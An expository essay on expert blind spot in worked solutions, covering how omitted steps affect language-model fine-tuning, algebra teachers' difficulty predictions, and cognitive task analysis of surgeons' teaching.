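# Expert blind spot and missing steps in expert-written worked solutions

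## What an expert's solution records and how a model is trained on it

A worked solution is a problem together with the written steps that lead to its answer. Teachers give worked solutions to students, and developers of language models use them as demonstrations, which are worked solutions or recorded performances that a model learns to imitate. The writer is usually an expert, and experts tend to misjudge what learners find hard and to skip steps they no longer notice. Education researchers call this expert blind spot. A student can ask about a missing step, but a model in training has only the text.

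Take the equation √(x+7) = x−5. An expert might solve it in four lines:

1. x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25
2. x² − 11x + 18 = 0
3. (x − 9)(x − 2) = 0
4. x = 9

Every line and the answer are correct. But someone who has only these lines cannot tell why the expert squared both sides, or why line 3 implies two numbers while line 4 contains only one.

An omitted step is an action, decision or inference that the solution needs but the written account leaves out. Some of the steps omitted here are plain procedure. The expert subtracted x+7 from both sides to get from line 1 to line 2, then looked for two numbers with sum 11 and product 18 to get to line 3. To get to line 4, the expert inferred that x must be 9 or 2, because a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero.

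The lines also lack the cue, the feature of the problem or situation that an expert uses to decide what to do next. Here the cue is that the square root is alone on one side. A student in the habit of isolating x might first add 5 to both sides, which gives √(x+7) + 5 = x. Squaring then gives x + 32 + 10√(x+7) = x², which still contains the root. The student has used the same operation as the expert but at the wrong moment, and nothing in the four lines would have helped the student avoid this.

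The expert also has to check the candidates, because squaring can add false solutions: a² = b² holds when a = b and also when a = −b. Line 1 is therefore true for any x that solves either the original equation or −√(x+7) = x−5. Substituting x = 9 into the original equation gives 4 on both sides, while substituting x = 2 gives 3 on the left and −3 on the right. An expert might rule out 2 faster by seeing that x−5 cannot be negative, so x is at least 5. Either way, the only sign of the check in the written solution is that 2 is missing from the answer.

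Finally, the solution shows no errors or repairs, though the expert's scrap paper may well have had some. A common slip is to write the square of x−5 as x²−25, which leads to x² − x − 32 = 0 and to the solutions (1 ± √129)/2. An experienced solver suspects a mistake because these answers are so messy for a textbook exercise, rechecks the expansion, and corrects it to x² − 10x + 25. A learner who makes the same slip can't learn how to notice or fix it from the written solution.

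Expert solutions can therefore omit steps, cues, checks, and errors with their repair. How much they omit depends on the problem. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that textbook solutions in high-school algebra show the general process by which people arrive at them, but that solutions to harder problems do not. They write the true history of a hard solution as q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a), where q is the question, the z are the earlier thoughts left out of the written solution, the s are the written steps, and a is the answer. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats. Contestants had to show that some starting point and line make every point a pivot infinitely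 often. The solution begins by choosing a line that splits the points into roughly equal halves. A reader sees why that choice is useful only after following the argument about how the line turns, which the writer had already worked out before writing the first step. The square-root example has no such leap. Each line follows from the one above, in the order in which a person would write them, and to that extent Xiang and colleagues are right about school algebra, but the solution still omits the cue and the check.

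### Why the material goes missing

Sometimes the expert cannot report a missing step, because long practice lets a skill run without attention, which makes it hard to put into words. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the neck, attributes experts' omissions to this automation of knowledge. An algebra teacher who squares both sides of an equation on seeing an isolated square root may be in the same position. Asking such experts to "include everything" is unlikely to help much, because they believe they already have.

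In other cases the expert knows the step but does not think it worth reporting. Andersen (2020), who interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, observes in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that they often leave gaps on purpose. The philosopher Don Fallis calls a gap enthymematic when the author has a full chain of reasoning in mind but does not state all of it. Hamami explains in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* that leaving out what anyone can easily rebuild from common background knowledge makes a new proof quicker to communicate. That justification depends on the reader, because a colleague can immediately supply the step rejecting x = 2, but a fourteen-year-old meeting such equations for the first time probably cannot.

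Fallis describes two other kinds of gap. An author leaves an untraversed gap when they have never directly verified that the steps follow, and an inferential gap when the chain of reasoning they have in mind is not a proof. These gaps can look identical on paper. The writer of "x = 9" may have substituted both numbers, or may have picked the larger one out of habit and been lucky. A reader can't tell which from the four lines, even though the final answer is correct.

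The remaining cause is that writers remove false starts because readers expect finished work to be clean. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2011), in *Does Mathematics Look Certain in the Front, but Fallible in the Back?*, review a long history of comments on this habit. The mathematician Reuben Hersh distinguished the "front" of mathematics, its ordered form in classrooms, textbooks and journals, from the "back", where mathematicians try different ideas and say "maybe". The mathematician Armand Borel wrote that papers, "omitting all the false leads", often run in the reverse of the order of discovery. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock dispute part of the complaint. Using video recordings of graduate lectures and doctoral supervision meetings, they argue that finished mathematics is a later stage of the unfinished kind, with the same standards of certainty, and that clean presentation is not what gives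 people wrong ideas about the subject. Their objection concerns how readers picture mathematics, but a textbook can portray mathematics accurately and still contain no false starts for a learner to study.

Writers outside mathematics have much the same habit. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, conjecture that the text used to train language models contains few or no examples of a mistake immediately followed by its correction, because a writer who notices an error deletes the line.

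The same kind of missing material can have different causes. A missing check, for example, can come from any of them. The cause matters to someone commissioning solutions because it suggests the remedy. Drafts may still contain material the writer tidied away, and a more specific instruction can get the expert to include steps that seemed too obvious to mention. Interviewing the expert or watching them work is necessary to recover what they cannot report.

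### How training uses the text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, a stage called pre-training, and then adapt it to narrower purposes. A reasoning trace is the text between a problem and its final answer, whether the model writes that text or trains on it.

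Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to predict, token by token, the text of given demonstrations. For one demonstration the quantity to be made small, the loss, is

loss = Σₜ −log p(tokenₜ | problem, text so far)

with the sum running over all tokens of the solution. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give this as the standard definition, averaged over the whole set of demonstrations. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the total down, so most of the pressure falls where the model had thought the expert's token unlikely.

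Suppose the model has reached the end of line 3 and gives probability 0.6 to continuing with "x = 9" and 0.3 to a sentence beginning with "Check". The expert's text continues with "x = 9". Training raises the 0.6, and because the probabilities add up to one, it lowers the total probability of the alternatives, including the check. The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the expert's text, so it doesn't depend on whether checking would have been wise at that point.

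The usual loss also treats a demonstration as the only right text. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a change to the method, argues that an expert's solution is one possible path among several, yet the loss trains the model to imitate every token of it uniformly. The square-root example has at least one other good path. Substituting u = √(x+7) gives x = u² − 7, and the equation becomes u² − u − 12 = 0, or (u − 4)(u + 3) = 0. A square root cannot be negative, so u = 4 and x = 9. The false solution is easier to spot on this route because it appears as u = −3. A model that gave this route a higher probability than the expert's would still incur a high loss on the expert's four lines.

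The "text so far" in the formula is always the expert's. If the model puts most of its probability on 8 in line 2, where the expert has 18, the error adds to the loss, but the next prediction still starts from the expert's 18. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, describe this resetting, known as teacher forcing, and contrast it with use, when the model must continue from its own output. They conclude that a model trained this way never learns to recover from failure, a claim that needs to be tested by experiment.

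The "expert" in these formulas need not be a person. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, define the loss over an "expert solution" but use traces from stronger models, keeping those that reach the correct result. Chandra and colleagues distinguish traces that people wrote and verified from traces that a model wrote, and divide the model's traces by whether the final answer is right. A program that checks only the final answer lets flawed reasoning through, and would accept both the four lines above and a lucky guess.

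Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't use the expert's text. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and an attempt gets a reward only when a program confirms its answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which openly documents a training recipe and introduced the method's name, uses a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from its starting point. Woodward and colleagues use a version that compares attempts at the same problem. They subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training makes the successful texts more probable and the failed ones less so. If all eight succeed, or all fail, every weight is zero and the model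 learns nothing from that problem. Woodward and colleagues note that the part of this loss that covers the successes has the same form as the fine-tuning loss, with the model's own successful attempts in place of the expert's solution. In the square-root example, the program needs only the correct answer, 9. An attempt that skips the check and ends with both 9 and 2 gets no reward, but one that guesses 9 still gets the full reward.

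Process supervision gives a model feedback on individual steps of a solution, not only on its final answer. It could mark the jump from line 3 to line 4 as unsupported even though the final answer, 9, is correct. Correction data, which Ye and colleagues call retry data, are training solutions that contain a mistake followed by its correction. For the square-root example, one might read: "x + 7 = x² − 25. No, the square of x − 5 has a middle term. x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25."

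### Detection, checking and recovery

The term "self-correction" often covers several different abilities. Detection is noticing that something has gone wrong, as when √129 turns up in a school exercise. Checking is deliberately testing a result, for example by substituting 9 and 2 into the original equation, and a careful solver does it whether or not anything looks wrong. Recovery is returning to a sound point and continuing correctly. It is called backtracking when the solver abandons a line of work and goes back to an earlier decision. For example, the student who added 5 and squared, and found the root still there, has to undo both moves.

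Ye and colleagues treat detecting an error and correcting it as separate skills, and anyone who tests a model for them should do the same. A solver may notice that x = 2 fails and still report it, or may miss the error by checking 2 only in line 1, where it passes, and not in the original equation.

Developers who want such behaviour in training text usually describe it by its wording. A filtering prompt in *DESIGNER* (2025) gives a passage of web text one point for verification, with "Let's check" as a sample phrase, and another for backtracking, where the writer abandons an approach that will not work and tries another. A prompt in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) tells a model to think aloud with "self-doubt and self-correction" and to avoid "textbook-style explanations". Both prompts describe fairly well what the expert's four lines lack,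 but wording is weak evidence of the behaviour. A solution can say "Let's check: yes, x = 9 works" without showing the substitution, and a solver can reject x = 2 without writing anything about it.

The loss alone does not determine what a model trained on cleaned-up expert solutions learns about noticing errors, checking results and recovering from mistakes. The model already has behaviors learned from its pre-training text, some of which may show people catching their own mistakes. Fine-tuning on clean solutions might preserve those behaviors or remove them. Whoever pays for the solutions has to decide which of the missing material is worth paying to restore.

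## Checking how well experts predict what learners find hard

Expert blind spot affects both how experts judge difficulty and how they write solutions, and their judgment is easier to test. Experts rank a set of problems from easiest to hardest for a particular group of learners, the learners attempt the problems, and the tester compares the experts' ranking with how hard the problems proved to be.

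Much of the evidence comes from school algebra. Nathan, Koedinger and Tabachneck (1997) addressed the question in a conference paper, *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs of Early Algebra Development*, and Nathan and Koedinger (2000) reported a full study in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*.

### The ranking test in algebra

The sample problems in the 2000 study are all based on one calculation. In the story version, Ted, a waiter, works 6 hours, makes $66 in tips and earns $81.90 in all, and the solver has to find his hourly wage. The same problem can appear without the story, either as a "word equation" (start with some number, multiply it by 6, add 66 and get 81.90) or as a symbolic equation, x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. Nathan and Koedinger class these three as algebra because the unknown comes at the start of the calculation. Each has an arithmetic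 version with the unknown at the end, such as (81.90 − 66)/6 = x. All six types have the same underlying relationships, so a difference in scores has to come from the presentation or the position of the unknown.

Sixty-seven mathematics teachers of grades 7 to 12 from one state in the American southeast ranked twelve problems by how hard they expected their own students to find them. The set had two problems of each of six types. Thirty-five mathematics education researchers from an online discussion group ranked six problems, one of each type, by how hard they expected students finishing a first algebra course to find them.

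Both groups generally expected algebra to be harder than arithmetic and tended to expect words to be harder than symbols. Of the 67 teachers, 70 per cent put the algebra word equation last, and only 8 consistently ranked symbolic equations as harder than the verbal problems. The researchers were more divided, and nearly half thought symbols made algebra easier but arithmetic harder.

The students' scores came from an urban high school, where 76 students took a test of all six types one year and 171 took it the next. The larger group got these percentages right:

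| | Story | Word equation | Symbolic equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80 | 74 | 56 |
| Algebra | 60 | 48 | 29 |
| Both together | 70 | 61 | 43 |

Koedinger's lecture slides *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning* give the last figure as 42. The smaller group averaged 66%, 61% and 45%. The teachers and researchers were therefore right about how hard algebra is compared with arithmetic, but wrong about how hard word problems are compared with equations. Students did about as well on an algebra story as on an arithmetic equation.

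To measure agreement, Nathan and Koedinger used Kendall's τ, which compares two orders pair by pair. When there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. The teachers' order and the students' results had a τ of 0.61. That is respectable, and it shows why a tester should look at the individual pairs as well. The teachers' correct judgments about arithmetic and algebra raised the total enough to obscure a consistent mistake about notation.

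Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, reported rankings by 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers. Middle school teachers made the best predictions and high school teachers the worst, although the high school teachers had extensive training in mathematics. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, in *Expert Blind Spot*, report a τ of 0.733 for the 30 middle school teachers, which is what 13 matching pairs out of 15 would produce, and a τ of 0 for the 39 high school teachers.

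The 67 teachers ranked the problems for their own students, but the scores came from students at a different school, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between the two groups of students. These differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because many of the researchers made the same mistake about algebra even though they knew roughly which students had taken the test.

### Why students did better on the stories

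The students' written work shows that they often solved the verbal problems without algebra. Many worked backwards from the total, a method that Nathan and Koedinger call unwinding. For Ted's wage, the student subtracts the tips (81.90 − 66 = 15.90) and divides by the hours (15.90 / 6 = 2.65). This takes two steps of arithmetic and no equation. Other students guessed an answer, tested it in the problem and adjusted it.

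Students used unwinding on more than half of the algebra story problems. On algebra problems, both informal methods succeeded about 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols succeeded about half the time. Students left 30% of the symbolic equations blank, more than twice the rate for any other type of problem. Nathan and Koedinger suggest that the informal methods did better partly because they have built-in checks. A student who guesses a wage tests the guess by working out Ted's total, whereas a student who rearranges an equation has to remember to substitute the answer back.

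The advantage has limits. Unwinding fails when the unknown appears more than once, so it can't solve the square-root example, √(x+7) = x−5. Guessing still works there because the answer is a small whole number, but it is unlikely to find an answer that isn't a whole number or a simple fraction. Koedinger's slides include a harder case, a pair of jeans that costs $38.24 after a 15% discount, where the equation x − 0.15x = 38.24 helps students more than the story does. An expert who had learned only that stories are easier would misjudge how hard that problem is.

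The teachers shared a belief about the order in which students learn, which Nathan and Koedinger call the symbol precedence view. On this view, students first learn arithmetic in symbols and apply it to stories, then learn to solve algebraic equations, and only then manage algebra stories. Nathan and Koedinger tested this by checking whether each student's pattern of successes fitted that sequence. A student who could solve arithmetic stories but not arithmetic equations, for example, would not fit. In the first sample, 62% of students fitted the symbol-first sequence and 91% fitted a rival sequence in which verbal skill comes first; in the second, the figures were 46% and 88%. Many students fitted both because the sequences share some stages. The scores also come from a single point in time, when all the students had already taken algebra, so they show which skills occurred together and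 only suggest the order in which students acquired them.

### Blindness, or a belief from textbooks

The high school teachers had reasons for their ranking, although the phrase "blind spot" suggests that experts fail to see something. They told the researchers that equations were easiest because they were "pure math", while a story had to be translated into an equation first. Their textbooks reflected the same theory of how students solve problems. Both of the textbook series that Nathan and Koedinger examined introduced symbolic procedures first, then presented stories as applications. The 67 teachers' ranking matched the textbook sequence (τ = 0.867) much more closely than it matched the students' results (τ = 0.61). The teachers may have absorbed the order from the books, but Nathan and Koedinger also allow that teachers and textbook writers may both have taken it from a wider view of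 how people learn mathematics.

Koedinger's slides trace experts' blind spot to how they learned algebra. Students have to learn to read equations much as they would a foreign language, but most of that learning happens without words, and they remember little of it. People fluent in algebra therefore notice the effort of reading a story problem but overlook the effort of reading an equation.

Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied 48 people preparing to teach in secondary schools, who had different amounts of mathematical training but little teaching experience. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach. People can therefore make this mistake without years of teaching. But those who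 had taken more mathematics courses had also used more mathematics textbooks, so the result fits both explanations.

It is also unclear whether training in teaching protects against the mistake. Nathan and colleagues cite Pamela Grossman's 1990 case studies of six English teachers, all strong in their subject. The three with professional teacher education chose 78% of the readings for an imagined ninth-grade class from literature for adolescents, while the three without it chose 72% from the literary canon. This suggests that training gives some protection, but the sample was only six teachers, and in Nathan and Petrosino's larger group the programme made no difference.

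Nathan and colleagues see the same fault on a national scale in the "New Math" of the 1950s, when American academics rebuilt school mathematics around set theory and number theory. They argue that the mathematicians mistook the logical organisation of their subject for a good order for learning it. Critics also complained that nobody had prepared the teachers, so expert blind spot can explain only part of the programme's failure.

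Trivia questions are useful here because they have no textbook sequence. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) asked 131 university students to answer 40 trivia questions. After each question, the participants saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through the set three times. Tullis and Feder compared the estimates with the scores of 100 other students and measured two kinds of accuracy. Calibration, the average estimate minus the average true score, shows whether a judge expects too much overall. Resolution, the correlation between estimates and true scores across questions, shows whether the judge can tell easy questions from hard ones. As the participants learned the answers, their overestimate grew from 9 to 12 percentage points and their resolution fell from 0.55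 to 0.49.

The changes are small. People who struggle with a question have some evidence that others will struggle too, and they lose that evidence once they know the answer. Tullis and Feder found that participants relied less on their own experience as they learned and had no better cue to replace it. A second experiment, in which half of the questions came without answers, complicates this account. Participants' overestimation of others grew only for the questions with answers, but their resolution, or ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, declined for both halves. Resolution was also better overall for questions whose answers they had seen. Knowing the answers seems to raise people's expectations of others more reliably than it impairs their judgment of which questions are harder.

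Experts also misjudge how much time beginners need. In a 1999 experiment described by OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to do simple mobile-phone tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time.

The algebra results probably have both causes. Knowing the material well can explain why experts expect too much of learners in general, but the match with the textbooks better explains why teachers placed story problems after equations. The difference matters for worked solutions because an expert who overestimates everyone would probably explain too little throughout, while one who misjudges which steps are harder would probably explain steps that learners can manage and hurry past those where they get stuck.

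### When experts predict well

The evidence from physics is more favorable to experts. Researchers in physics education judged the difficulty of problems from an introductory mechanics course, and their judgments agreed fairly well with students' exam results, although their expertise may have misled them on some types of question. In a second experiment, novices and graduate teaching assistants chose the harder of two exam questions, and those who knew more physics chose more accurately. These findings need not contradict the algebra results. Exam questions differ in many ways, including how much physics they require, which subject knowledge helps a judge to see. The algebra problems kept the mathematics constant and varied the presentation, and the teachers' training was least useful for judging the effect of presentation.

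Classroom experience may help teachers estimate students' overall success rate. Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, had 34 trainee teachers and 13 experienced ones solve ten tasks and estimate how many students in a ninth-grade class of 30 would solve each. The trainees overestimated real ninth-graders' success rate by 16 percentage points on ordinary tasks and by 7 on tasks redesigned to help beginners. The experienced teachers overestimated it by about 6 points on the ordinary tasks and underestimated it by about 1 on the redesigned ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 13 experienced teachers, the study could not establish that the two groups differed. In both groups, the estimates followed the teachers' own sense of effort more closely than the students' results, so even the experienced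 teachers were still judging difficulty by their own effort.

Asking experts in a brief to "remember that the reader is a beginner" is unlikely to help much. Tullis and Feder review earlier experiments in which neither explicit warnings nor instructions to take the other person's perspective reduced the bias.

Giving teachers feedback on their predictions looks more promising. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, Foster and Stannard (2026) describe their work at Loughborough University with seven secondary mathematics teachers. The teachers predicted what percentage of students would choose each option in multiple-choice questions, then saw the real percentages. Each wrong option represented a known error. Over 37 sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, all seven teachers improved, most sharply in the first three sessions. The average gain across a session was about 0.6 standard deviations. But Foster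 and Stannard report no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from learning how answers usually spread over four options. More accurate predictions also don't show that a teacher explains anything better.

In *How pedagogical content knowledge sharpens prospective teachers’ focus when judging mathematical tasks*, Brunner, Obersteiner and Leuders tracked the eye movements of 49 prospective teachers as they judged 20 tasks on functions and graphs. Teaching the participants about typical student errors helped them focus on the features that affect a task's difficulty.

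### Running the test before commissioning solutions

Someone who commissions worked solutions can run a small version of the ranking test in an afternoon, provided that suitable learners are available. The problems should be matched, so that a disagreement points to a particular feature. Four versions of the square-root example would do:

- A: √(x+7) = x−5
- B: √(x+7) + 5 = x, where the root is not alone on one side
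- C: "Add 7 to a number and take the square root. The result is 5 less than the number. What is the number?"
- D: √(x+7) = 4, where squaring produces no false solution

The answer to every version is 9. Working alone, each expert ranks the versions by difficulty, with ties allowed. For each version, the expert also predicts the percentage of learners who will solve it and the most common wrong answer. The ranking shows whether the expert knows which versions are harder, the percentages show whether they know how hard each one is, and the wrong answers show whether they know where learners slip. Experts should make their predictions on a first reading, since repeated exposure made Tullis and Feder's participants worse at telling easy from hard. They also need a description of the learners who will take the test, to avoid the mismatch in the algebra study.

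Suppose an expert ranks the versions D, A, B, C from easiest to hardest, and the learners' scores rank them D, C, A, B. Four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Both disagreements involve C, so the expert misjudged only the verbal version. With so few problems, one careless mistake can change τ a lot, so a real test needs several problems of each type and enough learners for the differences in score to be reliable. The tester should also keep the learners' rough work, because no one could have discovered unwinding from the scores alone.

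If the learner is a language model, its success rate over repeated attempts at each problem can replace the students' scores. The experts in these studies all predicted human performance, and a teacher who can tell what will confuse a fourteen-year-old may not be able to tell which problems a model will fail. The experts can then see the test results, as in the Loughborough sessions, and make predictions for a second set of problems to check whether they have improved.

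An expert who scores well at predicting what learners find hard may still leave steps out of a written solution. For example, an expert may correctly predict that many learners will answer "9 and 2" to version A, and still write "x = 9" without showing the check that rules out 2. None of these studies of judgment examined what the experts left out of their own written solutions.

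## Counting the steps an expert leaves out

The most direct way to find out what an expert omits is to compare the expert's own account with a fuller one and count the missing steps. The fuller account comes from cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews and observations that draw out the decisions and cues behind skilled work. Much of this research comes from surgical training, but the procedure can be used for algebra with few changes. Medical researchers use cognitive task analysis widely, and Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies that applied it to clinicians' decisions.

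An omission audit has five steps:

1. Record the unaided account. The expert writes the solution or teaches the task in the usual way, with an instruction to be thorough. This has to come first, because an interview would remind the expert of missing steps.
2. Interview several experts separately. The interviewer goes through the task with each one, using a recording if there is one, and asks what they did at each point, how they did it and what made them choose it.
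3. Merge the interviews into one reference list, which researchers often call a "gold standard". Jury (2015), in *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction*, merged interviews with three teachers of essay writing and had a fourth expert verify the result.
4. Label each item on the list as an action, a decision or a "how to" item, which explains the way to carry out an action. Decisions are easiest to recognise in the form "if this, then that".
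5. Mark the items that the unaided account contains. The omission rate is the number of missing items divided by the number on the list, worked out separately for each kind. Two people should do the marking independently, because many cases are arguable.

### A small audit

Suppose interviews with algebra teachers produced the ten items below for solving √(x+7) = x−5. The last column compares them with the expert's four-line solution, which runs from x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25 to x = 9.

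| | Item | Kind | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square both sides | Action | Yes |
| 2 | Collect all the terms on one side | Action | Yes |
| 3 | Factorise | Action | Yes |
| 4 | Write down both candidates, 9 and 2 | Action | No |
| 5 | Substitute each candidate into the original equation | Action | No |
| 6 | Multiply out (x−5)(x−5) term by term | How to | No |
| 7 | Look for two numbers with sum 11 and product 18 | How to | No |
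| 8 | If the root is alone on one side, square; if not, isolate it first | Decision | No |
| 9 | If you have squared, test the candidates, because squaring can add false ones | Decision | No |
| 10 | If a candidate fails the test, discard it | Decision | Arguable |

Item 10 shows why a second marker is useful. A generous marker would accept that the expert discarded 2, since it is missing from line 4. A strict marker would object that the four lines never mention 2 as a candidate, so a learner can't see that step. On the strict reading, the expert omitted 7 of the 10 items: 2 of the 5 actions (40%), both "how to" items and all 3 decisions.

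The total of 70% depends on how finely the list divides the work. Combining items 4 and 5 gives 6 out of 9, or 67%, and counting the two substitutions separately gives 8 out of 11, or 73%. The rates by kind are more useful because they show that this expert wrote down most of the actions but none of the reasons for choosing them. A request for "more detail" could easily produce extra lines of algebra and still not add items 8 and 9.

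### What the surgeons left out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, each to a junior doctor who only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and to be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and then the lead researcher reviewed the films and questioned them about their decisions. The interviews produced a checklist of 26 steps, such as getting the scope past a particular bend in the bowel, and a second list of decisions, such as how hard the doctor can push without causing harm. (The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others; the printed list has 16.)

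All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers scored each of them twice on the 26 steps, first giving credit for saying what to do and then only for explaining how to do it. The most thorough surgeon named 61% of the steps, explained 50% and mentioned 43% of the decisions. Another named half of the steps and explained only about a quarter.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of having surgeons describe the emergency insertion of a femoral artery shunt, a tube that keeps blood flowing past an injury to the main artery of the thigh. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and one, chosen at random, went through a cognitive task analysis interview.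 An eleventh surgeon approved the protocol from that interview. The four who relied on memory alone left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Heavy use of the instruments made descriptions more complete, but the interview produced a more complete and accurate description than either kind of free recall.

The third study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, has the best design. Sullivan and others filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency airway procedure, then interviewed them and three more surgeons to make the reference list. The list therefore no longer depended only on the experts being tested. It had 46 items: 27 actions, 14 pieces of clinical knowledge and 5 decisions. While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 71% of the knowledge items.

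The other omission rates, averaged over the surgeons in each group, were:

| | What to do | How to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, 3 surgeons teaching | 48% | 65% | 65% |
| Shunt, 4 surgeons recalling | – | – | nearly 70% |
| Cricothyrotomy, 3 surgeons teaching | 51% | 87% | 73% |

In both teaching studies, the surgeons named about half of the actions and did worse on the "how" and on the decisions. This pattern resembles the one in the square-root audit, although speaking over a patient is rather different from writing algebra at a desk. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each group had only three or four surgeons. The cricothyrotomy list also had only five decisions, so each one changes a surgeon's rate by 20 points.

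### Where the figure of 70% comes from

People who write about expertise often reduce these results to a single number. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, a training course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Jury writes that experts may omit "up to 70%" of critical information. MindEdge, an online learning company, makes the broader claim in a blog post that experts can't tell you 70% of what they do, and credits a study by Clark and colleagues.

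The closest match in the surgical studies is the shunt result, which covers only decisions and comes from four surgeons. It is easily confused with another 70% figure in the same paper, where Clark and colleagues report that cognitive task analysis was about 70% more complete and accurate than free recall. Taken literally, that means the interview produced 170 items for every 100 from memory, so free recall would have missed 70 of 170, or 41%.

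An older paper, *Instructional implications of cognitive task analysis* (Jury, Feldon and Clark, 2006), found that experts' reports omitted between 48% and 88% of the steps. The middle of that range is 68%, which may be where the 70% figure began, but "up to 70%" is the wrong summary of a range that reaches 88%. The paper also found few false statements, between 0% and 5.7%. This may be the more useful result for anyone who checks solutions, because a proofreader who looks only for errors will pass an account that is accurate but badly incomplete.

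In studies of three emergency or hospital procedures, small groups of surgeons left out roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the decisions on a researcher's list. They also left out about half of the actions in the two procedures where researchers counted them. No one has shown that experts leave out steps at the same rate in mathematics.

### How far to trust the reference list

An omission rate is only as good as the list of steps it is measured against. In these studies, cognitive task analysis produced the list and was then judged complete by it. Any step the interviews missed is also missing from the list, so it can't count against them. This circularity was especially strong in the colonoscopy study, where the list came from the same three surgeons whose teaching it measured, and one analyst did all the work. The shunt study has a similar weakness if it used the approved protocol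 as the standard, because the surgeon whose interview produced that protocol would be bound to score well.

Merging creates a different problem when experts use different methods. One teacher rejects x = 2 by substituting it, and another sees at once that x must be at least 5. A list that contains both methods will count each teacher as omitting a step that they never took and didn't need. This may have happened with the cricothyrotomy. The experts described 44% of the 46 items unprompted and 66% with the interviewer's prompts, so about 15 items were still missing after the full interview. Perhaps the surgeons couldn't recall them, but some may have been steps from other surgeons' methods.

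A better list draws on evidence besides interviews. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* studied a minimally invasive spine operation in German hospitals, using documents, observations of ten operations, interviews with 13 surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists, and an expert panel's review of the results. Testing a list for written mathematics takes less work. Someone who knows the basic operations but not the method tries to follow the list exactly. If they get stuck, the list lacks something, and if they succeed without an item, that item was probably optional for them. Alternative methods should be listed as alternatives, with credit for either.

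A more complete account is useful only if it helps learners, and the evidence that it does is hard to interpret. Feldon (2007), in *Implications of research*, concluded that the errors and omissions in experts' free recall get into teaching materials and hinder students. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average learning gain from instruction based on cognitive task analysis at 45% over current methods of task analysis. However, Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies changed both the source of the content and the design of the lessons. Some of the gain may therefore come from better lesson design.

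The audit also takes a long time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours for one procedure. A buyer of several thousand worked solutions can't do that for each one, but could make one list of steps for each type of problem and check a sample of solutions against it.

### Can't say, or didn't think to say

The surgical researchers attribute omissions to automaticity, the loss of conscious access that comes with long practice. Jury describes three stages, taken from the psychologist John Anderson. A beginner works from instructions and often talks through each move. With practice, the learner corrects errors and talks less. In the last stage, the expert carries out the procedure without words and so may have little to report. A teacher who has expanded (x−5)² thousands of times writes −10x without first saying "minus five x, and another minus five x."

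The rival explanation is that experts could report the steps but assume the listener already knows them. The teaching centre at Texas Christian University makes a version of this argument in *My professor is too smart to teach us*. Some items on the colonoscopy list fit this explanation well. The first is obtaining the patient's consent. A surgeon is unlikely to forget this step but might well think it too obvious to mention to a qualified doctor.

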